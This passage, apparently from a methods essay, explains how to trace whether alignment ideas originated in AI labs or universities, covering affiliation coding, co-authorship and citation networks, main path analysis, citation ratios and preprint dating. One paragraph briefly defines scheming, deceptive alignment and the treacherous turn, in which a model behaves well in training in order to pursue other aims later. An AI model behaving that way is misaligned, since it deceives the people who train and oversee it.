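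The ranking by leading organisation is less reliable than it looks, because its makers applied different rules to different organisations. A company counts as the leader only if its own authors lead the paper, so a lone DeepMind co-author among academics isn't enough. A fellowship programme counts as the host even if only the acknowledgments mention it. This is reasonable, because fellows often list another institution as their affiliation. But the makers also admit to being "intentionally lax" with non-corporate organisations, so Mila got credit for some papers that its members only co-authored or mentored, while DeepMind and Anthropic got no credit for such papers. Mila is only four papers ahead of Google DeepMind, and the laxer rule could easily account for that lead.

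The makers also estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, some of them in acknowledgments deep in an appendix. They couldn't retrieve 45 papers from ICML 2026 because their titles had changed between versions.

The list itself leaves a larger gap, because only about 600 of the safety papers had a confirmed link to any organisation or funder on it. The share was five of nine papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026. The remaining papers presumably come mostly from university groups that aren't on the list. The tracker is therefore good evidence that MATS leads more of these conference papers than Anthropic does, but it can't show that MATS leads more than any university does.

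### A co-authorship study of 200 papers

A group of social science PhD students treated joint papers as links between people and institutions instead of dividing the credit. They picked 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting with landmark papers and checking their choices against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students posted a draft of their study online and asked readers to find mistakes.

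In their network of people, each paper links every pair of its authors with a weight of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors. The students call this Newman's weighting and say it keeps papers with many authors from dominating the network. But the physicist Mark Newman's formula was 1/(n − 1), which makes each author's links from one paper add up to 1. With the square root, they add up to 1 on a two-author paper and 7 on a fifty-author paper, so large teams still count for more, though less than they would with no correction.

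In the network of institutions, a paper with *m* authors from one institution and *n* from another links the two with a weight of ln(1 + *mn*). The weight is 3.26 for five authors from each, and 2.30 for nine from one and one from the other. The students ranked the institutions by eigenvector centrality, which is high for those with strong links to other well-connected institutions. Elite universities ranked highest, while the three institutions with the most papers, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, ranked much lower.

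The students conclude from this that the labs are insular, which seems fair, but it isn't evidence of who had the ideas. A paper written entirely at Anthropic adds no link between institutions, even if half the field later uses it.

They also found that a small group of people connects much of the network. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile for betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. Most of them had changed employers in mid-career, rather than going into industry as students after their first few papers.

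A quarter of the 1,815 authors is about 454, and 60% of that is 272, which is more than the 182 who make up 10% of all authors. Those two percentages are probably compatible because most authors tie at zero, which leaves far fewer than a quarter of them above the cut-off. Someone with a single paper in the corpus scores zero because they connect only people whom the paper already connects, and they have also had little chance to show a second affiliation. The finding may therefore partly reflect that people with several papers are better connected than people with one. A fairer test would compare movers with non-movers who have the same number of papers.

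Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, objected in the comments that 200 papers was quite small. MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and he suspected that the fellowship programmes and other groups he listed would yield 400 to 500, many of them missing from the corpus. The students promised to check his links and eventually compare their results with a larger corpus. They had avoided keywords because they feared distorting the picture of such a fragmented field.

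Kidd's other objection was that fellowship programmes draw their mentors from other institutions, which might help explain why universities look so central. He has an obvious interest in seeing MATS's papers counted, but the students agreed that he might be right. They wrote that fellows might list their graduate programmes, which would cause work done close to industry to be counted as university work. They planned to check how many authors with several affiliations were mentors or former fellows. Another commenter suggested adding citations, and the students replied that co-authorship is less ambiguous.

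### People who move or hold two posts

The fellowship problem is part of a more general one, which is that each rule relies on the affiliation printed on the paper, and institutions give their researchers different advice about what to print. MIT generally wants authors to list the place where they worked when they did the research, even if they have since left. Cambridge University Press' *Author affiliations* accepts institutions that conducted, supported or approved the research. *Affiliations & Acknowledgements in Publications*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, which works on AI, tells newcomers to list both the Kempner and the place where they started the project. Two researchers who make the same move at the same time may therefore list different affiliations.

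Suppose the fellow on the invented paper is also a doctoral student at one of the two universities, and that the lab hires her shortly before publication. She could defend any of these choices:

| What she prints | Universities | Lab | Programme | First author's institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Programme |
| University | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | University |
| University and programme | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.05 | Shared |
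| Lab | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Lab |

Sometimes one of a paper's first and last authors works at a lab, and the other could list either that lab or a university as her affiliation. If she lists the lab, both count as lab authors and the paper looks like lab work with academic help, although the research is the same either way.

Careers like this are fairly common in alignment. MATS counts 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years. According to MATS, one fellow, Nina Panickssery, joined the summer 2023 cohort with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as her mentor. The work led to a paper on steering the language model Llama 2 by adding to its internal activations, and she then joined Anthropic. Assigning the paper to her later employer would credit Anthropic with work she did as a fellow, but ignoring her mentor would leave out Anthropic's part in it. Neither method could show who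 had the idea.

Interns and professors on leave at a lab can carry ideas between labs and universities. On a paper, such a professor may list the university, the lab or both. Few people seem to list both. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a study of 22 million articles across the sciences, in which at most 4.6% of authors with several affiliations combined a university with a company, though this counts only people who declared both. Strauss and colleagues found little co-authorship between labs and universities, but add that academic experts constantly move to the labs and back, so there is far more contact than joint papers show.

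### Coding affiliation by date

The usual remedy is to code where authors worked at the time of the paper, not where they work now. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) does this by using the affiliations recorded for each paper. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of big technology companies in language research, had annotators record where authors currently worked and consult the paper only if that was unclear. That is reasonable for studying current ties to industry, but in a study of origins it would count older university work as lab work if its authors had since moved to labs.

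Researchers can also reconstruct careers from a series of papers. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) built affiliation histories from 786,118 AI papers to find people who had moved from academia to industry. This method detects a move only when the person next publishes, so someone who joins a lab and publishes nothing for two years would still be classified as an academic during that time.

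OpenReview, the site that handles submissions for many machine-learning conferences, has better affiliation dates. It requires a start date for every position and an end date for past ones, according to its help page *Entering institutional data*. NeurIPS also asks authors to keep this history accurate for at least the last three years (*Conflicts of Interest*).

With those dates, a researcher can record each author's employer when the paper came out and when the project probably began. Suppose an author leaves a university for a lab on 1 September and posts a preprint on 20 November with the lab's name on it. If the project took six months, it began in late May, and more than half of the work was done at the university. The paper would go to the lab if coded by posting date and to the university if coded by start date. Since the project's length is usually a guess, three months and twelve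 months are worth trying too. If the answer keeps changing, the paper should count as joint.

When someone holds two posts, the record should list both, with dates. It also helps to note how long the posts overlapped. *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research* (2025), for example, separates transient double affiliations from persistent ones. A professor who has worked half-time at a lab for five years is a steadier channel for ideas than one who listed a second address on a single paper.

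Internships are the hardest affiliations to recover. NeurIPS generally has authors declare them as personal conflicts rather than as career history, so a profile that looks complete may omit an internship the author held while working on the paper. Acknowledgments and CVs sometimes mention it. Otherwise, somebody has to ask the author.

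## Building the citation network and measuring flow between labs and universities

A citation network is a graph whose points are papers and whose arrows are references. Drawing each arrow from the cited paper to the citing one is convenient because an idea would travel in that direction if the later authors took it from the earlier ones. Some software draws the arrows the other way, which doesn't change the results if it does so consistently.

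An invented network of six papers is small enough to work through by hand. A and B are the oldest papers, and E and F are the newest. C cites A and B, D cites B, E cites C, and F cites C and D. The network has six arrows, each running from a cited paper to the paper that cites it: A→C, B→C, B→D, C→E, C→F and D→F.

### Direct citation, coupling and co-citation

The simplest link is direct citation, in which one paper cites another. It is the only basic link with a direction, so it is the most relevant to tracing how ideas spread, but a citation shows only that the later authors knew of the earlier paper.

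An early test of direct citation used the history of DNA research. *Citation Analysis as a Method of Historical Research into Science* describes how researchers took Isaac Asimov's book *The Genetic Code* as their standard. They drew one diagram of the events and connections in the book and another from the references in the papers that reported those events. The two diagrams matched well. But Asimov had already picked out the important events, so the test couldn't show whether references would lead to the right papers without his selection. Finding those papers is usually the hard part of a dispute over an alignment idea's origin.

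Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same earlier work, and the more references they share, the stronger the link. In *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers*, Kessler (1963) sorted a large number of papers into groups this way by machine and found that papers in the same group were closely related in subject. In the six-paper network, C and D are coupled because both cite B, and E and F because both cite C.

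Coupling needs only the reference lists of two papers, so it can be measured as soon as both are out. This makes it useful for investigating suspected concurrent invention. If a lab and a university post papers with the same idea a week apart, and the papers share 20 references but don't cite each other, the two groups may well have reached the idea from the same starting point. But a group that borrowed the idea could also have borrowed the references. Coupling also works for units larger than a paper. *Bibliographic coupling*, a history of the method up to 2020, lists authors and journals among these units, and the same calculation would work for comparing a lab's whole output with a university department's.

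*Co-citation in the scientific literature* (Small, 1973) introduced co-citation, which counts how many later papers cite the same two papers together. In a network where C cites A and B, and F cites C and D, each of those pairs has a co-citation count of one. The count can keep rising for decades and reflects how later researchers group the earlier work, so it is mostly evidence about prominence. Bikard's list of candidate twin discoveries also relies on researchers citing two papers side by side.

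Small compared the methods on particle physics papers and found that co-citation patterns broadly agreed with direct citation but differed a good deal from coupling. Two papers can draw on the same sources without later papers citing them together, so calculating both coupling and co-citation is worthwhile.

### A main path worked by hand

Main path analysis traces whole chains of references. Hummon and Doreian (1989) introduced it in *Connectivity in a Citation Network*, using the DNA papers from the earlier test. The method weights each arrow by how many routes through the network use it, then follows the heavy arrows from the oldest papers to the newest.

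Hummon and Doreian proposed three weights. The easiest to calculate by hand is a fourth, the search path count, which Batagelj, in *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis*, added later. For an arrow from paper u to paper v,

w(u→v) = N⁻(u) × N⁺(v)

N⁻(u) is the number of routes from the oldest papers to u, and N⁺(v) is the number of routes from v to the newest papers. A paper at either end of the network counts as one route to itself. Two routes lead to C, one from A and one from B, and two lead from C, one to E and one to F. One route leads to D, and one leads from it.

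| Arrow | Routes to its tail | Routes from its head | Weight | Weight without A→C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→C | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| B→C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B→D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C→E | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C→F | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D→F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The five routes are A–C–E, A–C–F, B–C–E, B–C–F and B–D–F. As a check, the weights of the arrows leaving A and B add up to five, as do the weights of the arrows entering E and F.

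The heaviest arrows run from A and B to C, and from C to E and F, so the main path starts at both A and B and leaves out D. If A is a university's preprint and B is a lab's, they share credit as origins.

Now suppose C omits its citation of A, or the database loses the reference. The last column shows the new weights. A has no arrows left, so it drops out of the network, and B becomes the only origin. The analysis now traces everything to the lab, even though A may be a year older than B and C may have taken the idea from A.

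If B→C is missing instead, A→C keeps its weight of 2 and every other arrow has a weight of 1. The path then starts at A, although B stays connected to the network through D. One missing reference out of six can therefore change which side the idea is attributed to.

The software can also break the tie when no reference is missing. Batagelj adds an artificial starting point with an arrow to each of the oldest papers. Three routes begin at B and two at A, so the arrow to B has more weight, and a program that always follows the heaviest arrow will start at B.

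Papers that appear years later also affect the result. If three new papers cite only D, four routes lead onward from D instead of one. The weight of B→D rises from 1 to 4, and the main path now runs from B to D and leaves out A and C, even though nobody has discovered anything new about A or B. The main path measures prominence by showing which line of work later authors built on. Researchers still have to check the dates to find out who came first.

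### Loops

The route counts work only if no chain of references leads back to where it started, as *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite(TM)-based historiograms* (2009) points out. Authors can create such a loop by revising a preprint to cite a newer paper that cites the preprint.

Combining all versions of a paper into one record can create loops in the citation network. Suppose a university posts a preprint in March, a lab cites it in May as concurrent work, and the university adds a reference to the lab's paper in July. With versions combined, the two papers cite each other. Batagelj found 11 pairs of papers that cited each other in the literature on self-organising maps, a type of neural network. In a set of physics preprints from arXiv, combining versions produced much larger loops.

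He describes several ways to remove the loops. One is to merge the papers in a loop into a single point, as he did with the 11 pairs. Another is to delete an arrow in the loop. A third is to give each paper in the loop a second point for its preprint and redirect the references inside the loop to the preprints.

The choice among these methods usually matters little, but it is important in a dispute over origins because two groups with the same idea are likely to add references to each other's papers. Merging those papers hides the dispute, and deleting a citation requires the researcher to decide by hand which paper comes first. Separating preprints from published versions is the better choice here because it keeps both papers and both references.

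### How far to trust a main path

Different methods can draw different main paths through the same citation network, though any one of them can look like a history of the field. In Batagelj's example, following the heaviest arrow at each step and choosing the route with the largest total weight gave paths that began with the same papers and then diverged. Hummon and Doreian's search path link count lets routes start at any paper, not only the oldest, which gives more weight to later arrows. In the six-paper network, it raises the weights of C→E and C→F from 2 to 3 and D→F from 1 to 2, and leaves the other three arrows unchanged.

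Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, tested the method on artificial networks and 22 real ones, most of them citation networks. They concluded that relying on a single path is too restrictive and often misleading, because many other routes are almost as good. They also warned that journals tend not to publish negative results, so the many papers reporting that main path analysis worked are weaker evidence than they seem.

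They recommend keeping every paper on any of the longest chains, measured by number of references. This is easier to compute and usually captures most of the main path. In the network behind an Ebola vaccine, this method picks out 201 of 153,448 documents. In the six-paper example, every chain has two references, so all six papers qualify, including D. That is an improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing references, since A still disappears without A→C.

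In Price and Evans's network of computer science preprints, the longest chains contained only 10% of the papers on the main path, far below the share in most of their networks. They suspect that this network has an unusual structure. It has 10,352 papers and 11,114 references, or about one reference per paper, while a typical computer science paper cites dozens of works, so most of the literature these papers cite must lie outside the network. A corpus of alignment preprints with no forum posts, web articles or older papers could easily have the same problem.

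Other researchers have checked main paths against their own knowledge of a field. *Intermediacy of publications* (2018), for example, traced a route from a 2004 paper on finding communities in networks to a 2017 paper on mapping science. The main path ran through more than 50 publications, many of them unfamiliar to the researchers, who were experts in both fields. They preferred a measure that treats each reference as active with some probability p and calculates how likely a paper is to lie on an unbroken chain of active references. If p is 0.5, a chain of two references is unbroken a quarter of the time and a chain of fifty almost never is, so the measure favors short routes. These routes went through well-known papers, which made more sense to the experts, but familiarity is a poor test of whether an idea first appeared in an obscure paper.

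A heavily used citation route can also pass through work that turned out to be wrong. *Cited References and Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) as Two Different Knowledge Representations* (2016) reports a main path of 40 papers that included a retracted paper. Sixteen other papers on the path cited it, 13 of them in the years after the retraction. The researchers treat a main path as a heuristic that needs checking by other means, which seems right. For tracing an idea's origins, a main path is a reasonable way to choose 30 or 40 papers to read.

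### Measuring flow between groups

To compare labs with universities as groups, researchers can ignore citation chains and count how often each group cites itself and the other. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 papers, 300 from labs and 700 from universities, with 10,000 references among them.

| Citing papers | References to lab papers | References to university papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 2,800 | 1,200 | 4,000 |
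| University | 1,500 | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Both | 4,300 | 5,700 | 10,000 |

The Citation Preference Ratio compares the citations a group receives with the number expected from its share of the papers:

CPR = citations received ÷ (all citations × the group's share of papers)

Labs wrote 30% of the papers, so we would expect them to receive 3,000 of the 10,000 citations. They received 4,300, for a ratio of 1.43. Universities received 5,700 against an expected 7,000, for a ratio of 0.81. Both labs and universities appear to draw disproportionately on lab papers.

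The rows of the table show that the labs' high overall score comes entirely from labs citing themselves and each other. The universities cited lab papers 1,500 times, against an expected 1,800 (30% of their 6,000 references), a ratio of 0.83. The labs cited lab papers 2,800 times, against an expected 1,200, a ratio of 2.33. Anyone who reports this ratio should therefore report it separately for each citing group.

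Outgoing Relative Citational Prominence (ORCP) starts from the citing side. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, devised it to study how language-processing research cites other fields. For references from group g to group f,

ORCP = share of g's references that go to f − average of that share over all groups

Lab papers make up 70% of the labs' references and 25% of the universities', so the average share is 47.5%. The labs' score for citing labs is 70 − 47.5, or 22.5 percentage points. A positive score means that a group cites the target group more than average.

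The score can differ a lot from the raw share. Psychology was among the fields outside computer science that language-processing papers cited most, yet its score was −5.0 because other fields cite psychology much more. Language-processing papers scored 73.9 for citing computer science, more than double the 32.6 that computer science papers scored for citing their own field.

With only two groups, ORCP can show that labs and universities cite differently, but it can't show which side is more inward-looking. Their scores for citing their own side are always equal, because each is half the difference between how often the two groups cite a given side. In the example, the universities' score for citing universities is 75 − 52.5 = 22.5, the same as the labs' score for citing labs.

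Wahle and colleagues also propose a diversity index, equal to one minus the sum of the squared shares. A group that cites only one kind of paper scores zero. The labs, with shares of 70% and 30%, score 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42. The universities, with 25% and 75%, score 0.375. So the same table can make either side look more insular:

| Measure | Labs | Universities | More inward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
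| Citations to own group ÷ expected number | 2.33 | 1.07 | Labs |
| ORCP towards own group | 22.5 | 22.5 | Neither |
| Diversity index | 0.42 | 0.375 | Universities |

The ratio is the best of the three for this purpose because it adjusts for the number of papers labs and universities have each written. If universities write most of the papers, even authors who pick references at random will mostly cite university papers.

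The expected number also needs to account for publication dates, since authors can cite only what already exists. Suppose labs wrote half of a corpus, but mostly in its last two years, and only 20 of the 120 papers that predate a university group's March 2023 paper came from labs. We would then expect one in six of the group's references to be to lab papers. Using one in two would make the group appear to be ignoring the labs.

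### Industry-funded papers, 2018 to 2022

Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, applied CPR and ORCP to AI research. They studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and the papers' roughly 1.8 million outgoing references, concentrating on 2018 to 2022. They used the funding acknowledgments recorded in Scopus to classify the papers as industry-funded, funded by public or non-profit bodies, or unfunded.

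Industry-funded papers made up about 10% of the total, but by 2021 AI papers were citing them disproportionately often. On ORCP, industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average, which Gnewuch and colleagues describe as moderate insularity. The other two groups were more insular than industry on this measure.

That comparison may reflect the sizes of the groups more than their citation habits. Suppose the three groups have 10%, 50% and 40% of the papers, and that authors in each are 1.2 times as likely to cite a paper from their own group as one from another. All three then have the same preference for their own papers, but their ORCP scores are 1.7, 4.6 and 4.4. The smallest group scores lowest because it has few papers to cite. Equal insularity would produce roughly the result described, with a score of about 2 for industry and higher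 scores for the other groups.

Gnewuch and colleagues also conclude that industry-funded research is becoming more insular. Between 2018 and 2022, the average share of references going to industry-funded work rose by 41% among industry-funded papers, but it also rose by 44% among publicly funded papers and 39% among unfunded ones. Because all three groups cited industry-funded work more, the increase looks like growing prominence rather than insularity.

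The age of references differs little between industry-funded papers and others. Gnewuch and colleagues measured it as the average gap in years between each paper and the works it cites, so a 2022 paper that cites one work from 2010 and one from 2020 has a mean reference age of seven years. The average was 4.79 years for industry-funded papers, 4.92 for other funded papers and 5.03 for unfunded ones, although a table in the appendix gives the last figure as 5.08. With either figure, the gap between industry-funded and unfunded work is about three months. That is hardly evidence that one group neglects the older literature, though with so many papers even a gap that small can be statistically reliable.

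The paper classes 12% of industry-funded papers as highly cited, compared with 4% of other funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages come from the h-index, the largest number h such that a group has h papers with at least h citations each. Industry-funded papers had an h-index of 570, which is 12% of the 4,801 papers in that group. The citation threshold therefore differs by group, at 570 for industry-funded papers, 893 for other funded papers and 380 for unfunded ones. Median citations are easier to compare, and industry-funded papers also rank first on that measure, with 86 compared with 44 for other funded papers and 10 for unfunded ones.

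The larger difficulty in comparing labs with universities is that the study sorts papers by funding. A university group with a grant from Google counts as industry-funded, while a paper by a lab's own staff may acknowledge no outside funder and so could well count as unfunded. Gnewuch and colleagues chose acknowledgments because they wanted to trace money directly, which makes sense, but their three groups can't be used to separate labs from universities.

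The study also covers AI as a whole and ends in 2022, before much of today's alignment literature appeared. It omits NeurIPS, one of the main conferences for alignment papers, because the researchers couldn't match it in their version of Scopus. They used ICML instead.

### Earlier counts by affiliation

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) sorts papers by where their authors worked. The data cover 2012 to 2021 and contain about 72,000 university papers, 1,500 company papers and 3,800 with authors from both. Company papers averaged 83.6 citations, joint papers 70 and university papers about 17.

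A few papers account for much of the companies' lead. Google's paper on the language model BERT had more than 15,000 citations, which alone adds about 10 to the average across the companies' 1,500 papers. Without Google's papers, the company average falls to 41.3, and without those of the three largest companies, it falls to 24.3. The medians are much closer, at five citations for company papers, excluding Google's, and three for university papers.

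Company papers' lead in citations seems to be particular to AI and fairly recent. In 2012, company and university AI papers averaged nearly the same number of citations. When Färber and Tampakis repeated the analysis for electrical engineering, company papers averaged 7.4 citations and university papers 8.3.

These counts include citations from anyone, so they measure prominence rather than flow between labs and universities. Universities wrote over 90% of the papers, so most citations to company papers probably came from university authors, but the study doesn't break citations down by the citing author's affiliation.

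Färber and Tampakis also describe earlier work by Hagendorff and Meding, who looked at 10,000 papers from three conferences between 2015 and 2019. University papers took up fashionable terms such as "adversarial" and "reinforcement" about two years later than company papers. This lag comes closer to measuring movement, because it has a direction and doesn't depend on references. But a university researcher may have coined a term long before it became common in company papers, and the comparison starts only in 2015.

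### Measuring flow within alignment

None of the studies described so far measures citation flow between labs and universities within alignment. Strauss and colleagues counted the citations each institution received, the PhD students' study of 200 papers mapped co-authorship, and the 2026 conference tracker counted papers by organisation. Figures for AI in general can't be assumed to hold for alignment, which is a tiny part of AI research with more non-profits and fellowship programmes, and whose authors may not cite in the same way.

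A 2024 study by Giziński and colleagues may be the closest work on AI as a whole. It compared the citation networks of large technology companies and academia and tracked the spread of recurring ideas, or "memes". According to Gnewuch and colleagues, the study found that papers with authors at those companies attracted a disproportionate number of citations, and that the most influential papers came from collaborations between companies and academia.

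A study of alignment would need the table of references from the invented example, with extra rows and columns for non-profits and joint papers. Joint papers are especially important because combining them with other lab papers can hide a large difference. Suppose that 100 of the 300 lab papers also have university authors and receive 1,100 of the universities' 1,500 references to labs. The universities' ratio is 0.83 for all lab papers, but 1.83 for joint papers and 0.33 for papers written entirely at labs. In a real field, the obvious explanation would be that university researchers mostly learn about lab work through people they know, and the next step would be to find out who those people were.

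The study should also leave out references in which authors cite their own earlier papers. These can make a lab look insular when its researchers are only continuing a project, and a lab with a few large teams will have many of them. In the invented table, removing 1,000 such references would reduce the labs' references to lab papers from 2,800 to 1,800, out of 3,000 remaining references. The labs' ratio for citing themselves would fall from 2.33 to 2.

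Even a well-made table of citation counts can't show which references acknowledge a borrowed idea and which are courtesies. One person could roughly estimate how many acknowledge a borrowed idea in each direction by reading the sentence around each reference in a random sample of 200 that cross between labs and universities. This would take a few days and give better evidence of transmission than any of the ratios.

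## Finding and dating the first public statement

The first statement of an idea may be in a document that hardly anyone cites, so a citation network can miss it and someone has to look for it by hand. The search starts with three or four recent papers on the idea and traces the works they cite for it, then the works those cite, until none of the remaining references contains the idea. The starting papers should come from groups that don't work together, because close colleagues often share references, and their papers will all lead back to the same earlier work.

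The references may run out because the idea used to have another name. People now use "scheming" for the worry that a model will behave well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. In 2019 the usual term was "deceptive alignment", and in 2014 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described a "treacherous turn". These terms don't mean quite the same thing, so it helps to write the claim in one sentence before deciding which older texts contain it.

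The next step is to search forums, theses, talks and company websites, which databases cover badly. A thesis may have a chapter that its author published two years later or not at all. A talk may survive as a line in a workshop programme, a set of slides or a recording. The programme usually has the best date, since recordings can go online months after the talk. If any of these sources uses another name for the idea, the search starts again with that name.

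### Peaks in the years that a field cites

*Detecting the historical roots of research fields by reference publication year spectroscopy* (Marx, Bornmann and colleagues, 2013) describes a quicker way to find old works that a field still cites. The method, RPYS for short, extracts the references from all the papers in a field and counts them by the year of the cited work. When a year has many more references than its neighbours, one or two works usually account for the excess. RPYS finds such years by comparing each year's count with the median for the five years centred on it.

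Suppose the papers in a corpus contain these references to works from around 1999:

| Year of cited work | References | Five-year median | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 11 | | |
| 1997 | 14 | | |
| 1998 | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| 1999 | 47 | 15 | +32 |
| 2000 | 15 | 16 | −1 |
| 2001 | 18 | | |
| 2002 | 16 | | |

The peak is in 1999. If 35 of the 47 references to work from that year are to a single paper, that paper is a candidate root, and without it the year would have about as many references as the years around it. Experts in the field then have to read the candidates and judge what each one contributed.

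Marx and colleagues tried the method on 23,443 papers about graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick that physicists first isolated in 2004. The four clearest peaks came from works of 1859–60, 1898, 1947 and 1958, and a review of graphene's history by other researchers cited all four. These works mostly deal with graphite or graphite oxide, so a keyword search for "graphene" would probably have missed them. The review also cited two 1840 papers by Schafhaeutl that produced weaker peaks, though Marx and colleagues regard them as possible precursors of the 1859–60 work. A peak's height depends on how often the field cites a work, so the earliest work may have only a small peak or none.

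Some of the citations behind a peak may also have been added in hindsight. The 2004 discovery paper cites nothing older than the 1980s, and the discoverers didn't discuss the history until 2007. For three of the four old works, citations from graphene papers began to rise sharply only two years after the discovery. Marx and colleagues accept that later researchers may have looked for precursors and constructed these roots, and that RPYS can't distinguish such roots from real ones. Citation errors can also produce peaks. In their second test, on solar cells, a small peak in 1847 came mainly from mistaken citations of a paper by R. Kohlrausch.

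Alignment is a harder case because so much of its literature is recent. Suppose alignment papers contain 900 references to works from 2019, 1,400 to works from 2020, and 2,300, 3,600 and 5,200 to works from the next three years. The median of the five counts is 2,300, which is the count for 2021, so the deviation from the median for 2021 is zero. It would still be zero if one landmark paper accounted for 300 of the 2,300 references, because the 2021 count is the middle value with or without them. As long as the counts rise every year, the method shows no peaks. It is more useful for tracing alignment's older roots, in fields such as economics and cybernetics, than for resolving a dispute over two papers from 2023.

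*Revolutions in science* (2022) warns that including too many peripheral papers will lead to mistakes about a field's roots. For new fields whose papers are hard to collect by keyword, *Telling the Early Story of Solar Energy Meteorology* (Scheidsteger and Haunschild, 2019) starts from one important "marker" paper and analyses the works that later authors cite alongside it, which produced a list of seminal papers up to the 1990s. The same analysis could be done for alignment in an afternoon with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the marker, though a different marker might well give different roots.

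The history of RPYS itself illustrates backward search. *Detecting the historical roots of tribology research* (2016) credits the method to a 2014 publication by Marx and colleagues, but their preprint dates from July 2013, and three of them had a paper on it at a conference in Vienna that month. They write in the preprint that they built on a method Kostoff and Shlesinger proposed in 2005, and that Derek de Solla Price had already discussed the analysis of reference years in *Little Science, Big Science*. They date that book to 1974, the year of a German edition, but it first came out in English in 1963. They also thank Malcolm Walker of the Royal Meteorological Society, who prompted the work by asking which old papers meteorologists cite most. The date of origin therefore depends on what is being traced. The name goes back to 2013, the procedure partly to 2005, and the general idea perhaps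 to 1963.

### What each timestamp proves

Most documents have several dates, and they prove different things.

| Timestamp | What it proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv version 1 | The authors had submitted that text by then | The public may have seen it days or weeks later |
| Later arXiv version | The authors had submitted the revised text by then | Databases may give the new text the date of version 1 |
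| OpenReview submission | The conference had a paper from these authors by then | Some conferences keep submissions private for months, and authors can revise the file |
| Conference date | The paper was public by then at the latest | A preprint may be a year older |
| Company web post | Little by itself, since the company chooses the date | Staff can change the text and keep the date |
| Forum post | The author posted something that day | The author can add to the post later under the same date |
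| Code commit | Where a change comes in the code's history | The date comes from the programmer's own computer, and the code may have been private |
| Web archive copy | The page contained that text when the archive copied it | The page may be much older than its first copy |

For an arXiv paper, people normally use the date stamp on the first version. According to arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, this stamp records when the author completed the final "Submit Article" step, before the paper was public. Under the schedule on arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, a paper that arrives just before 14:00 Eastern time on a Friday normally goes public on Sunday evening, and one that arrives just after goes public on Monday evening. If that Friday is 30 January 2026, both papers have a January date stamp but an identifier beginning with 2602, for February, because arXiv assigns identifiers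 in the month of announcement.

A paper waits longer to be announced if arXiv puts it "on hold" for checks, and the announcement date can be hard to recover afterwards. Hernandez (2019), in *Date of appearance in feed*, asked arXiv to include the announcement date in the data that programs can download. Erick Peirson replied for arXiv that most of its other interfaces had the same limitation, and that it planned to fix this. Researchers can also look for the date in saved copies of the daily announcement pages. The date under a paper's title is unreliable, because some source files insert the current date automatically and arXiv regenerates the PDF from those files on request. In *Why Does My Paper Give the Wrong Date?*, arXiv advises readers to use the stamp in the left margin instead.

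The announcement date is better for establishing priority, since nobody could read the paper before then. The submission date is better evidence of independence. If one group submitted its paper on Friday and a rival's appeared on Sunday, the first group can't have taken the idea from the rival's published paper.

Confusing one version of a preprint with another causes larger errors than any of this. In the invented case from the beginning, a university group posts a preprint on 4 March and a lab publishes the same idea on 20 May. The idea is to have a second copy of a model check the first copy's answer without seeing its reasoning. Suppose that in version 1 of the preprint the second copy does see the reasoning, and the group first withholds the reasoning in version 3, posted on 2 September. Anyone who opens the preprint today gets version 3 by default, finds the idea there, and sees that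 the paper dates from March. The university seems to lead by eleven weeks, but the lab leads by fifteen, and the university group could have taken the change from the lab's article. arXiv keeps the earlier versions, so checking takes a few minutes.

Databases encourage dating errors when they store only one date for each work. Depending on the database, it may be the date of the first preprint, the conference or the journal issue. If only the year is known, the database may record the date as 1 January, so a corpus with unusually many papers from that day can't support arguments that depend on differences of weeks.

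Web pages and forum posts have no public version history as reliable as arXiv's, but archived copies can narrow down when a passage first appeared. If a copy from 17 May lacks the passage and one from 22 May has it, the passage appeared between those dates, whatever date the page displays.

### Rules that shift the dates

Some authors with a finished paper weren't free to post it. From 2018 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs several of the main language-processing conferences, had an anonymity period that began a month before the submission deadline and lasted until the authors received a decision or withdrew. ACL would reject a submission if its authors posted or updated a signed preprint during that period. They could post a signed preprint before the period began, or an anonymous one during it. The ban on updates was meant to prevent "flag planting", in which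 authors post a placeholder early and fill it in later.

Suppose ACL's submission deadline is 15 January and decisions come out on 1 April. A university group that finishes its paper on 20 December and wants to submit it can't post it under its own name until 1 April. A lab team with no plans to submit to ACL finishes the same work on 10 February and posts it that day. The lab's paper appears publicly 50 days before the university group's, although the lab finished 52 days later.

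ACL's anonymity period, during which authors could not post preprints of their submissions, applied equally to labs and universities. It therefore distorts a comparison between them only if one group submitted to ACL conferences more than the other. It could also make some dates earlier, because authors had a reason to post a preprint before the period began.

ACL adopted a new policy on 12 January 2024 and has had no anonymity period since the 15 February deadline that year. Submissions must still be anonymous, but ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles them, lets authors post and discuss named preprints at any time. The policy was still in force in August 2026, when ACL's author guidelines applied the old restrictions only to deadlines before 12 January 2024. Authors can also have ACL Rolling Review publish their submission as an anonymous preprint, which has a date but no affiliation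 until someone identifies the authors.

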